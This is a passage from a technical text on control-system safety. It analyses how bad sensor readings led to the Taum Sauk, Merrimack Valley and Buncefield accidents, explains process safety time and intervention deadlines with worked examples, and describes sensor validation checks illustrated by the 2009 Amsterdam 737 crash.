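The lowered cut-off allowed for a sensor error of fixed size. With the cut-off at a reading of 1594 ft, the pump would stop at a true level of $1594 + \Delta z$, so the wall was safe as long as the sensors had risen by less than 3 ft. At the end the reading was 1593.7 ft and the true level about 1597.7 ft, an error of 4 ft. Before 2004 the plant had used a winter cut-off of 1589 ft for the last pump. At that setting the same error would have left the water 4 ft below the lowest panel.

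It is uncertain when the error became so large. The panel mainly blames a slip of about 2 ft late on 13 December, but the gauge in the plant had shown a gap of 4.2 ft that morning. Both can be true, since the pipes tended to straighten when the flow reversed. A correction based on one day's error was therefore unreliable the next day.

A check on the rate of rise could have caught the slip. FERC found that the reading rose just over a foot in 20 minutes, when two pumps should have added about 3 ft. Something similar had happened two days earlier. The computer recorded and displayed these values, but nobody had programmed an alarm for a level that failed to rise while both pumps were running.

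The gauge in the plant was an independent check on the reservoir sensors because it measured pressure in the conduit that carried water up the mountain. Its readings had matched theirs closely in the winter months of early 2005. However, it was less precise, it indicated the level only when the machines were idle, and its readings differed more from the sensors' in warm weather. An alarm with a fixed threshold might have sounded needlessly all summer, but a person comparing the two readings on the morning of 13 December would have seen that a 2 ft correction was no longer enough.

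The backup system consisted of two metal probes that completed a circuit when water touched them. At first they hung at 1596.0 and 1596.2 ft, and either could stop the pumps. Then people weakened the system step by step:

- On 1 December 2004, the day after a probe had tripped a pump, a consulting engineer added a delay. From then on the probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds.
- Somebody raised the probes to about 1597.4 and 1597.7 ft. Investigators never learned when or why.
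- In February 2005 the engineer changed the program so that both probes had to be wet, where one had been enough. He had made the same change to the low-level probes, and said that he wanted the two pairs to be consistent.
- In September 2005 a wrong variable name cut one pump's program off from the probes altogether. This made no difference on the night, because that pump had already stopped.

The probes hung beside a stretch of wall whose top was at 1598 ft, so they seemed low enough there. Elsewhere the bank had settled, and 33 wall panels were lower than the upper probe. In an email of 7 October, a staff member noted that the lower probe should have responded to the high water in September. The staff member offered to lower the probes, but explained that their height kept ordinary waves from causing false trips.

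FERC calculates that the original either-probe rule with a 10-second delay would have stopped the pump and prevented more than 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. But the lower probe was five inches above the lowest panel, so some water would still have gone over, and nobody knows how much the bank could have withstood.

After lowering the cut-off, staff checked the true level by eye only once a week. The reservoir also had no spillway, a channel that carries surplus water away safely. Hendron and colleagues call this omission "a most important root cause" and conclude that a spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the collapse. Their judgement is hard to dispute, because a spillway would have worked whatever the instruments showed. They treat the bank's weakness as secondary. Pumps also overfilled Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir of the same period that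 had no spillway either, but its bank of clean, compacted rock survived. The rock bank at Taum Sauk contained a lot of sand and finer material, and water running down its steep face washed it away.

### Merrimack Valley, 13 September 2018

A technician inspecting the sensor pipes at Taum Sauk could see that something had come loose, but an inspector checking the pressure regulators in Merrimack Valley, north of Boston, would have found nothing wrong with them.

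Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied part of the valley through cast-iron mains dating from the early 1900s. The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) reports that 14 regulator stations fed these mains. Each station reduced the gas pressure from about 75 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) to about 0.5 psig, the pressure that stoves and boilers use. Houses on a low-pressure network like this one have no regulators of their own, so their appliances receive gas at whatever pressure is in the main.

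A regulator is a sensor, controller and actuator in one mechanical device. A thin pipe called a sensing line transmits the main's pressure to it. When people use gas and the pressure drops, the regulator opens further, then closes again as the pressure recovers. Each station had two regulators in series. The "worker" controlled the pressure, and the "monitor" was a backup that would limit it if the worker failed.

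#### How the reading went wrong

The company was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. It laid the plastic main in 2016 and joined it to the network, but the sensing lines of the station at Winthrop Avenue stayed on the old main. For two years this did no harm, because gas flowed between the two mains and the pressure in both was the same. On the afternoon of 13 September 2018 a crew disconnected the old main, about half a mile from the station:

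1. The crew closed the valves on a small bypass pipe, the last link between the mains, and cut it.
2. The pressure in the old main began to fall. The sensing lines carried the falling pressure to both regulators.
3. The regulators opened to restore it. The extra gas flowed into the plastic main and on to the houses, and none of it reached the old main.
4. The sensed pressure therefore kept falling, and both regulators opened fully.

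The crew had turned a closed loop into an open one without touching the regulators. The sensing lines still measured the pressure in their pipe correctly, but that pipe no longer supplied any customers. For decades its pressure had also been the customers' pressure, and nothing in the regulators could detect when that stopped being true. The NTSB later had the regulators examined and found no deficiencies.

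The monitor regulator could not protect the houses because it sensed the same main as the worker regulator. It had its own sensing line, which would have protected them if the worker regulator had jammed open or if something had broken that regulator's line. But a single action removed the information that both regulators needed. The NTSB calls this a common mode failure, a kind of common-cause failure.

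#### Timeline

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 16:00 | The crew isolates the old main. Within minutes its gauge on the plastic main shows more pressure than expected. |
| 15:57 | Monitoring equipment records a sudden rise in pressure. |
| 16:04 | A first high-pressure alarm reaches the control room in Columbus, Ohio. |
| 16:06 | The controller telephones the technician on call. |
| 16:11 | The fire department in the city of Lawrence receives its first notification. |
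| 16:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears a loud rush of gas, turns down the two regulators and isolates them. |
| 17:19 | A gauge at a house near the work site still shows 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure. |
| 19:24 | Crews have closed the valves that shut down the network. |

Most of the damage came from appliance flames that set fire to houses. Several homes exploded. An 18-year-old man died when a chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, and the fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. The authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave the area, and some customers waited three months for their gas to return.

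#### Why each interception point failed

The best opportunities to prevent the accident came before work began. Columbia Gas prepared written instructions for each construction job, but none for moving the sensing lines. The crew followed its instructions exactly on the day of the accident. The company's review of the plans did not require a signature from the department that looked after the regulators. The construction leader signed the review, although he had written in a 2016 email that the lines would eventually have to be moved. The employee who received that email later left the company.

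The company also knew the danger in general terms. In 2015 its parent, NiSource, warned staff in writing that a regulator cut off from its sensing line would open and might cause a catastrophe. The warning called for regulator specialists to take part in any digging within 25 feet of a station. NiSource wrote this rule to protect sensing lines from excavators, so it did not cover the crew in Lawrence, which cut the lines off from the network while working more than 2,000 feet away.

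NiSource later argued that the city's suspension of the work for about a year and a half contributed to the accident, because nearly all the project's staff changed during that time. The NTSB rejected this, saying the same work order would have caused the same accident two years earlier. That is true of the order as written, but several people on the original team knew that the lines had to move, and one of them might have spoken up. NiSource's argument still reflects poorly on the company, because it implies that safety depended on particular employees remembering a step that nobody had written down.

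Controllers in the control room could see the pressure but could not operate the valves remotely, so 33 minutes passed between the first recorded rise and the technician's arrival at the right station. The NTSB lists measures that could have protected against overpressure during the work: relief valves, temporary valves that slam shut at high pressure, or people standing at critical points ready to close valves by hand. Columbia Gas used none of them. After the accident, the company installed a high-pressure network, which needs a regulator at every meter, so one fault in the main is unlikely to affect many homes.

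The station nevertheless met federal rules. These required a design in which no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", could disable both the regulator and its backup. Both examples involve damage to the station, and neither resembles disconnecting a pipe half a mile away. But a similar accident had already happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that contained the regulators' sensing lines. The regulators opened and sent excess pressure to more than 750 customers. Nobody died, and the NTSB published its findings the following year.

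### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Buncefield was a large fuel depot near Hemel Hempstead, north of London. Britain's safety and environmental regulators set out the causes of its destruction in a 2011 report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, after an official board had spent several years investigating.

Petrol arrived at the depot by pipeline. Supervisors in a control room watched each tank's level on a screen and ended the delivery when the tank was full enough. A gauge in the tank supplied the level reading and also triggered a series of alarms as the level rose. A separate switch, set above these alarms, was meant to sound its own alarm and stop the delivery automatically if the tank became too full.

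| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December, about 19:00 | Tank 912 begins to receive unleaded petrol at about 550 cubic metres an hour. |
| 11 December, about 03:05 | The gauge sticks with the tank about two-thirds full. The delivery goes on. |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof of the tank. |
| 05:38 | Security cameras show a white mist spreading from the walled area around the tank. |
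| 05:50 to 06:00 | The flow in the pipeline rises to about 890 cubic metres an hour. |
| 06:01 | Somebody presses the fire alarm. The cloud of vapour explodes almost at once. |

The gauge was stuck for about two and a half hours before the overflow. In that time, about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol entered the tank, at 550 cubic metres an hour, while the level on the screen did not move. As with the overflow at a French refinery in 2009, the unchanging reading was the clue that the gauge had failed. All the alarms that depended on the gauge stayed silent because the displayed level never reached their thresholds.

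The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They logged only some of the faults, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor found a lasting fix. As at Taum Sauk, people had grown used to working around an instrument they knew was unreliable.

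The high-level switch should have made up for this. Staff tested it with a lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier did not make this clear to the contractor who installed the switch, and people thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Nobody fitted the padlock, so the switch could not work, but it would look no different from a working one until the liquid reached it.

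The supervisors also had no simple way to notice that the level reading did not match the delivery. They did not control the flow in this pipeline, and they did not know that it increased sharply shortly before the explosion. The increase came too late to cause the overflow, but it added to the spill. More than 250 cubic metres had escaped by the time of the explosion. The investigation board had earlier estimated that the overflow began at about 05:20 and that about 300 tonnes spilled, which is a larger volume, but the difference matters little for explaining the cause.

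The wall around the tank was meant to catch spilled liquid. But as the petrol fell from the roof, it broke into droplets and formed a cold, heavy cloud, which flowed over the wall and across neighbouring land in the still air. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and warned the staff. The fire alarm also started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from that pump probably set off the explosion.

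More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, largely because the accident happened early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Fuel and firefighting liquids leaked through the containment walls and reached the groundwater. Estimates of the total cost run to about £1 billion.

### Interception points in the three accidents

The table sets the accidents side by side, in the order in which a wrong reading travels towards damage.

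| Interception point | Taum Sauk | Merrimack Valley | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the reading | Computer recorded an impossible drop in level, with no alarm for it | None in the regulators | Flat line on the screen for two and a half hours |
| Comparison with another measurement | Gauge in the plant, 4.2 ft higher, with no alarm on the difference | Gauge on the new main, read by a crew that did not control the regulators | Volume delivered by the pipeline, not set against the level |
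| Limit on the controller | Cut-off 2 ft lower, which was too little | None: regulators free to open fully | None that worked without a level measurement |
| Backup protection | Probes higher than parts of the wall | Monitor regulator with its sensing line on the same dead main | High-level switch without its padlock |
| Physical barrier | No spillway | No regulators or relief valves at the houses | Wall that could hold liquid but not vapour |
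| People | Weekly look at the water; repair waiting for a diver | Plans without the crucial step; control room without remote valves | Supervisors used to a gauge that stuck |

The backup row is the most troubling, because each site had equipment meant to cope with a failure of the normal control. At Taum Sauk people had moved and reprogrammed it, at Buncefield they had never put it into working order, and in Merrimack Valley it relied on the same source of information as the device it was backing up. None of this equipment failed through wear or bad luck, so buying more reliable components would have changed little. A realistic test might have exposed the faults at Taum Sauk and Buncefield, for instance by checking the height of the probes against the lowest point of the wall, or by operating the switch as staff had left it. But the regulators at Winthrop Avenue would have passed a test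 on the morning of the accident.

There were also earlier warnings. Taum Sauk had overflowed in September, the Buncefield gauge had stuck 14 times and El Paso had burned in 1977. Only the staff at Taum Sauk changed the automatic control in response, and they adjusted for the size of the error but did not yet fix its cause.

These three accidents are a biased sample, because investigations this thorough happen only when every interception point has failed. When a float switch stops a pump as it should, a technician resets it and nobody writes a report. Readers can therefore learn from these accidents how protection can fail, but can't use them to estimate how often it does.

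### What larger collections of accidents add

The French Ministry of Ecology's study of automation draws on 345 accidents involving sensors in four industrial sectors, recorded in its ARIA accident database. The ministry judged that an appropriate sensor could have prevented 43% of them or made them less serious. In most of these cases the sensor was missing or unsuitable, which points to a weakness in design as much as in maintenance.

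Sensors and actuators account for 92% of the malfunctions in OREDA, the oil companies' reliability database. A designer who wants fewer breakdowns should therefore look first at these devices, which are in contact with the process, and last at the electronics between them.

Neither figure gives the probability that a bad reading will cause harm. ARIA records events that came to the authorities' attention, so it is more likely to include fires, spills and injuries than near misses. It doesn't count the sensors that worked, so nobody can turn 345 accidents into a rate. The 43% also rests on judgements made after the event, when it is easy to name a sensor that would have helped. Taum Sauk had level sensors, backup probes and a pressure gauge in the plant, but lacked a firm mounting, sensible settings and an overflow. It would probably still count towards such a figure.

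OREDA counts equipment faults, whether or not an accident followed. It would list the stuck gauge at Buncefield as a sensor fault. The Taum Sauk sensors are harder to classify because their supports failed. The Merrimack Valley regulators would not appear at all, because they were sound but measured the wrong thing. Leaving out such accidents makes control systems look easier to protect than they are. OREDA's figures also stop in 2009 and come from an industry with more money for maintenance than a small waterworks has.

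Gas networks have a newer but small record. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reviewed seven earlier accidents, from 1969 to 1992, in which high-pressure gas had entered low-pressure mains. In three of them, a worker's error let gas through a connection between the two systems. In another three, a bulldozer, a backhoe and water from a broken main, respectively, damaged equipment in or near a regulator station. The seventh was the El Paso accident. NiSource added four cases of excess pressure in its own companies between 2004 and January 2018, two of which involved debris in a valve or regulator. In the most recent case, debris had settled in both the worker regulator and the monitor regulator at the same station.

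## Working out how much time there is to intervene

At Buncefield, petrol ran into the tank for about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the first spill, so sending somebody out to close a valve by hand could have worked. In Merrimack Valley, dangerous pressure built up within minutes, and the same response had little chance. A designer should estimate the time available before choosing interception points, because it determines which ones are worth building.

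### Process safety time and the fault-tolerant time interval

Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the automatic shutdown system did not act. This definition comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance on IEC 61511, its standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants (IEC, 2003). A second edition of the standard's main part, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), has since replaced the first. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of equipment users, takes the same definition from the parent standard, IEC 61508, and adds that the shutdown must be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

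Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval". *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the standard's definition, the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The chip maker Texas Instruments calls this similar to process safety time in one of its safety manuals. For most purposes it is, but process safety time can also start with a failure in the process itself, such as a burst pipe. Because the car standard uses the minimum time, the designer has to assume that a camera will freeze when there is a stationary lorry ahead, even though the same fault would be harmless on an empty road.

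Engineers can usually establish when a fault began, but it is harder to determine when the hazardous event begins. According to *Process Improvements*, the car industry relies on subjective judgement to do this. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) states that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the time between the two among the parts of a system but gives very little guidance on how.

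### The time inequality

A protective measure prevents the harm only if all its delays fit into the process safety time $T$:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{lag}} < T$$

- $t_{\text{detect}}$ runs from the failure until a reading crosses the limit that triggers the measure. Slow sensors and signal filters lengthen it.
- $t_{\text{decide}}$ is the time a program or a person takes to choose a response, plus any deliberate delay.
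- $t_{\text{act}}$ is the travel time of the valve, brake or other actuator.
- $t_{\text{lag}}$ is the time for which the process keeps moving towards harm after the actuator has finished.

In cars, the first of these delays is called the fault detection time, and the rest make up the fault reaction time. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that their sum must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) points out that if a fallback takes over, the sum must also include the time taken to switch to it.

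If a shutdown system works continuously and is the only protection, IEC's guidance requires the time between its automatic self-tests, plus the time needed to reach a safe state, to be less than the process safety time. The whole interval counts because a fault can occur just after a test. If the tests run every ten minutes and the process can cause harm eight minutes after a fault, the fault may cause an accident before any test finds it.

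PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining magazine, gives real engineering figures for a steam line cooled by water sprays. The line normally runs at 230°C, and the equipment downstream can withstand 280°C. In a simulation of a spray failure, the process safety time was 6 minutes 56 seconds. The steam took 44 seconds to reach the trip setting, the temperature at which the shutdown responds. The designers had added a 5-minute delay before the shutdown acted. That delay took up 72% of the process safety time, and 1 minute 12 seconds remained for the shutdown itself.

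### How much margin to leave

The usual advice is that a shutdown should finish within half the process safety time. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum post, justifies this by the uncertainty in the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic safety functions (SIFs), considers the rule somewhat arbitrary and bases the margin on ageing instead. Valves stick and sensors foul, so a shutdown gets slower over the years. If its response time grows by a fraction $g$ each year, then after $n$ years it has gone from $t_0$ to

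$$t_n = t_0\,e^{gn}$$

The half rule covers ten years of ageing if the response time grows by 7% a year, which doubles it over that period. Dearden calls that rate "disconcertingly high". He suggests 0.5% a year for electrical equipment that should not slow down, 2% for valves and sensors in clean fluids, and 7% as a starting value where crystals, corrosion or biological growth could interfere. At these rates, a valve that closes in 60 seconds when new would take 63, 73 or 121 seconds after ten years. Dearden offers the rates for want of anything better and advises engineers to replace them with measurements from regular tests.

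Dearden's method is more informative than a flat 50%, but it covers only one source of error. If the inflow to a tank is 60% higher than the designer assumed, the process safety time shrinks by more than a third, regardless of how the valve has aged. A narrow margin therefore makes sense only where the designer knows $T$ well.

The half rule also depends on when the clock starts. The IEC definition starts it at the failure, while Dearden starts it at the trip setting because the time of the failure may be unknown. The forum post uses both starting points within a few lines. In the steam example, half of 6 minutes 56 seconds is 3 minutes 28 seconds. If an engineer compares that figure with the valve's closing time alone, a valve that needs three minutes passes the test, even though only 72 seconds remain when it starts to move. A consultant on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the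 IEC definition only partially helpful for specifying equipment and describes work on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", though this is one participant's account of an unfinished revision.

### A fuel tank with a doubtful gauge

An invented tank, 25 m across, receives 550 cubic metres of petrol an hour. Its cross-section $A$ is about 491 square metres, so the level rises by 1.12 m an hour. With a gap $G$ between the petrol and the overflow, and an inflow $Q$, the time left is

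$$T = \frac{A\,G}{Q}$$

The gauge shows a gap of 1.5 m. The table gives the time left if the gauge is right, if it reads 1 m too low, and if the inflow also rises to 890 cubic metres an hour, as it did at Buncefield.

| Situation | Real gap | Inflow per hour | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge correct | 1.5 m | 550 m³ | 80 minutes |
| Gauge 1 m low | 0.5 m | 550 m³ | 27 minutes |
| Gauge 1 m low, inflow higher | 0.5 m | 890 m³ | 17 minutes |

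If the level is uncertain, the time left is uncertain too. The operator's screen shows the same level in all three rows, but in two of them the tank overflows before a technician can make the half-hour trip to a hand valve, even though there seems to be plenty of time.

At the lower inflow, each metre of gauge error shortens the real time by 54 minutes, whatever the gap. That is a sixth of the time available with a 6 m gap but two thirds with a 1.5 m gap, so the same error does the most harm when the tank is nearly full and the operator most needs to know how much time is left.

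A stuck gauge causes a further problem. If it sticks at a gap of 1.5 m, somebody who repeats the calculation an hour later still gets 80 minutes, while the real figure is 20. A cautious designer uses the largest plausible gauge error $\delta_{\max}$ and the largest possible inflow $Q_{\max}$:

$$T_{\min} = \frac{A\,(G - \delta_{\max})}{Q_{\max}}$$

This works for a gauge with a known tolerance, but not for a stuck one, whose error keeps growing.

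Engineers also use the calculation in reverse, to convert a response time into the level at which an alarm or shutdown must act. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed Buncefield, describes a tank 24 m across in which the level rises by 2.43 m an hour. The company had timed its staff in emergency exercises and allowed ten minutes for stopping the flow, during which the level would rise about 0.4 m. The overfill level was 20.4 m, so the company set the final alarm at 20.0 m, an earlier alarm at 19.6 m and the normal filling level at 19.2 m. Each layer had its own ten minutes, because time spent responding to the first alarm is no longer available for responding to the second.

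For a different tank with an automatic shutdown, the guidance allows two minutes, or only 8 cm. It describes this as a bare minimum that may need to be increased to allow for surges in the level and for petrol that expands after the flow stops. The calculation also leaves out sensor error, which designers should allow for according to IEC's guidance. A sensor that reads 10 cm low would use up the whole margin.

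### A braking car

An invented car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its controller needs 0.5 seconds to start the brakes, which then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. For speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 + 33.3 \approx 43\ \text{m}$$

Suppose the forward sensor freezes and shows an empty road while a lorry stands 60 m ahead. At constant speed the car would hit the lorry in 3 seconds. Although stopping takes 3.8 seconds, the car can still stop with 17 m to spare, because braking also delays the collision. The time inequality is too pessimistic when the response slows the process down, so engineers compare distances instead. At its initial speed, the car covers the spare 17 m in 0.8 seconds, and something has to detect the frozen sensor within that time.

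If the car is travelling at 22 m/s while its speed sensor shows 20 m/s, its stopping distance is 51 m, which is 18% longer than the distance calculated from the sensor reading. A 10% difference in speed has this larger effect because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) applies elementary mechanics to commercial trucks, where many companies develop the electronics and find it hard to agree on a common safety concept.

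### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which stopping or correcting the controller no longer prevents the harm. The invented car reaches it 43 m from the lorry, two seconds before impact. Braking after that cannot prevent the collision because the brakes need time to engage and the car's momentum carries it forward.

Acting late can still reduce the harm. If the controller starts to respond 30 m from the lorry, the car hits it at about 12.6 m/s instead of 20 m/s, with 40% of its original kinetic energy. A designer should therefore keep a protective measure active after the point of no return, but should not count on it to prevent the accident.

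*The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on automated driving, turns the idea into a calculation that the vehicle repeats as it drives:

1. Take the planned path and assume that the vehicle follows it for a further time $\theta$.
2. From that moment, assume emergency braking.
3. Predict the risk along the combined path, using each of the system's models of the surroundings.
4. Find the largest $\theta$ for which the risk stays below a threshold in every model.

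The result is the "last safe intervention time". Because the condition must hold in every model, the most pessimistic model determines the deadline. This gives some protection against a single faulty sensor, but none if every model omits the same lorry.

Suppose the invented fuel tank's inlet valve takes two minutes to close, and another 20 cubic metres then drain into the tank from the pipe. At the higher inflow, about 15 cubic metres enter while the valve closes. Together they raise the level by 7 cm, so a command to close the valve comes too late once the petrol is within 7 cm of overflowing. The spill is then still a little over two minutes away, and anyone looking at the tank would see nothing wrong. A runaway reaction can pass its point of no return much earlier, when it starts to produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it, while the pressure in the vessel may still be normal.

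The deadline for starting each measure depends on how long the measure takes. In the fuel tank example, with 17 minutes left, a technician who needs 20 minutes is already too late, while an automatic shutdown that needs two minutes can wait another 15. The British fuel storage guidance applies the same reasoning to alarms. Between the alarm and the point of no return, the operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out.

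### Where the estimates go wrong

Barnard and Creel (2015), in *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*, observe that engineers often put off estimating the process safety time. By the time they do, the valves and alarm settings may already be chosen. The estimation methods also vary in quality. Roche and Summers, in *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, list expert judgement and extrapolation among them.

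Straight-line extrapolation works for the fuel tank because the level rises at a steady rate. It overestimates the time left when a process speeds up. Suppose a pressure doubles every minute and has reached an eighth of the safe limit. It rose by a sixteenth of the limit in the last minute, so a straight line gives 14 more minutes, but the pressure will reach the limit in three.

Designers can also overestimate the time available by assuming that the normal control system will help. In the steam example, the simulation assumed that this system did not respond to the fault, and PTQ states that a shutdown must work without any favourable action by it. This rule is especially sensible when readings are bad, because a controller with a wrong state estimate may be driving the process towards the limit. In that case, a calculation that assumes a steady valve position would overstate the time left.

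Some delays, like the 60-second wait on Taum Sauk's backup probes, are easy to leave out of the estimate because each looks small to the person who adds it. In a car, a function may depend on many computers, and *Centralization potential* notes that delays grow as designers spread the work among more components. Testing the complete chain, from the sensor to the stopped flow, measures all these delays together.

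Stopping a pump does not always stop the flow, because liquid may continue to run through it by gravity. The fuel storage guidance allows a pump to be used as the means of shutdown only if this flow would not overfill the tank at an unacceptable rate. A faster valve is not always suitable either, because the guidance requires valves to close without causing damaging pressure surges in pipes and hoses.

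### What can act in time

The table below is a rough guide to which measures are fast enough. Plants and vehicles differ, and human response times vary especially widely. A "yes" means only that the measure has time to act, if it works and a person or system has detected the danger.

| Time available | Physical barrier | Automatic shutdown | Fallback | Remote operator | Person on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
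| Milliseconds | Yes, if it has no moving parts | Only electronic action, such as cutting a motor's current | Only if the backup controller is already running | No | No |
| Seconds | Yes, including many relief valves | Yes, with fast actuators | Yes, if the process tolerates the switch | Too slow to rely on | Only somebody already at the controls, and not reliably |
| Minutes | Yes, within its capacity | Yes, if the valve can close fully in time | Yes | Sometimes, with a clear alarm and a remotely operated valve | Only if close to the equipment |
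| Hours | Yes, until it fills up | Yes | Yes, if its own readings stay sound | Yes | Yes, unless the site is remote or unsafe to enter |

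## Checking whether a reading can be trusted

Apart from a physical barrier, these measures start only after a person or a program notices that something is wrong. The earliest opportunity to notice a bad reading is when it arrives, before the controller acts on it. Engineers call a check at this point sensor validation. The simplest checks take a line or two of software, while the most thorough need extra sensors or a calculation of what the reading should be.

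### Device diagnostics and out-of-range signals

Many industrial sensors send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). On the example tank, 4 mA could stand for an empty tank and 20 mA for water at the 5 m rim, so 3 m of water gives 13.6 mA. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a cut cable, which carries no current, can be distinguished from an empty tank. A program that converts 0 mA into a level gets −1.25 m, which a range check can reject as impossible. Many sensors also test their own electronics and push the current outside the normal range when they find a fault.

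These checks catch broken cables, lost power and many electronic faults. They miss any wrong value that falls inside the range, so a sensor that is stuck at 3 m or reads 25% low passes.

Records from radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground, give some indication of how many faults diagnostics miss. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after one of its two altimeters gave a height of −8 ft during the approach. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) includes Boeing's estimates for aircraft of this family in 2008: 2,075 incidents in which an altimeter did not work or an error message appeared, and 456 in which an altimeter gave a wrong height without any warning. By those estimates, the diagnostics missed about 18% of the faults. The real share may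 be higher, because a fault without a warning is easy to overlook. The crashed aircraft's recorded data contained 148 wrong heights in 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them.

The left altimeter's computer passed its self-test even after the crash. Its manufacturer suggested that the signal might have leaked directly from the transmitting antenna to the receiving antenna, in which case the electronics would have measured a real signal that had never reached the ground. The Board found no single root cause.

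A passed self-test can also mislead maintenance staff. The altimeter's computer kept a memory of irregularities, but the Board found no sign in the maintenance records it examined that anyone had read it in the 14 months before the crash. Reading the memory is not an obvious step when the self-test finds nothing wrong. Mechanics swapped computers and antennas instead, and the wrong heights continued.

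### Rate-of-change and stuck-value tests

If a program stores earlier readings, it can check whether the new one has changed at a believable rate. The example tank's pump raises the water by 5 cm a minute, so a reading that jumps by 50 cm in a minute must be wrong. A week after the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board said that the left altimeter's reading had suddenly changed from 1,950 ft to −8 ft. An aircraft descending at 1,000 ft a minute would need almost two minutes to lose that much height.

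A rate test detects only the jump. The next reading, also −8 ft, passes because it has not changed. After a jump, the program therefore has to keep rejecting readings until they return to a believable value or a person clears the fault. If the change was real, for example because a pipe burst and the tank emptied, the program will reject correct readings during an emergency.

A stuck-value test measures how long a reading has stayed the same. A constant reading is correct when nothing is moving, so the test should run only when the process ought to be changing. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2006) likewise tells plant staff to stop a transfer and find out why if the level does not rise as expected while they are pumping into a tank. A working sensor's reading usually fluctuates slightly even when the water is still, so hours without any fluctuation suggest a frozen reading, unless the software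 rounds small changes away.

Tests for sudden jumps and flat readings both miss slow drift. A water-level reading that sinks by 1 cm a day never jumps, and the water's normal movements keep it from looking flat.

### Comparing redundant sensors

If two sensors measuring the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. That is enough for the example tank, because the controller can stop the pump whichever sensor has failed. Comparing two sensors is less useful on an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, but it can still keep a function such as MCAS from acting on a single bad reading.

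With a third sensor, the program can choose a reading by median selection, which means sorting the three readings and using the middle one. Suppose the sensors in a tank read 3.00, 4.02 and 4.05 m, and the lowest is stuck. The average is 3.69 m, so a controller that used it would keep filling a tank already above its 4 m target. The median is 4.02 m. However wrong one sensor is, the median stays within the range of the two sound readings, whereas the average shifts by a third of the error.

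Two-out-of-three voting applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions by triggering a shutdown when at least two of three sensors signal the need for one. This gives the same result as comparing the median with the limit, since the median is above the limit exactly when at least two readings are. The table compares ways of connecting float switches that stop a pump.

| Arrangement | If one switch fails to respond to high water | If one switch gives a false high-water signal |
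|---|---|---|
| One switch | The tank overflows | The pump stops needlessly |
| Either of two | The pump still stops | The pump stops needlessly |
| Both of two | The tank overflows | The pump keeps running, as it should |
| Two out of three | The pump still stops | The pump keeps running, as it should |

The engineer at Taum Sauk changed the backup probes from "either of two" to "both of two".

If each of three sensors is wrong with probability $p$, and their faults are independent, the probability that two or more are wrong at once is

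$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p$ = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The formula no longer holds when one cause affects several sensors together.

### Three aircraft with spare sensors

The Turkish Airlines 737 had a second altimeter that worked correctly throughout the approach. Its autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left system recognised its own reading as faulty. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the left system classed −8 ft as valid:

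1. With the aircraft at about 2,000 ft, the autothrottle entered a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown, which normally starts below 27 ft. It reduced the engines to idle.
2. The autopilot was using the right altimeter and kept following the path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift.
3. At 750 ft the speed fell below the 144 knots that the crew had selected.
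4. At 460 ft, about a minute and a half after the thrust reduction, a device shook the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift.
5. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over and the autothrottle, still switched on, pulled them back. By the time the pilots applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled at about 350 ft, too low to recover.

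Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Board also found that the crew had failed to monitor the speed and should have abandoned the approach earlier. In a study of the crew's situation, Dekker (2023) points out that the cockpit had no failure flag, warning or light for the altimeter fault.

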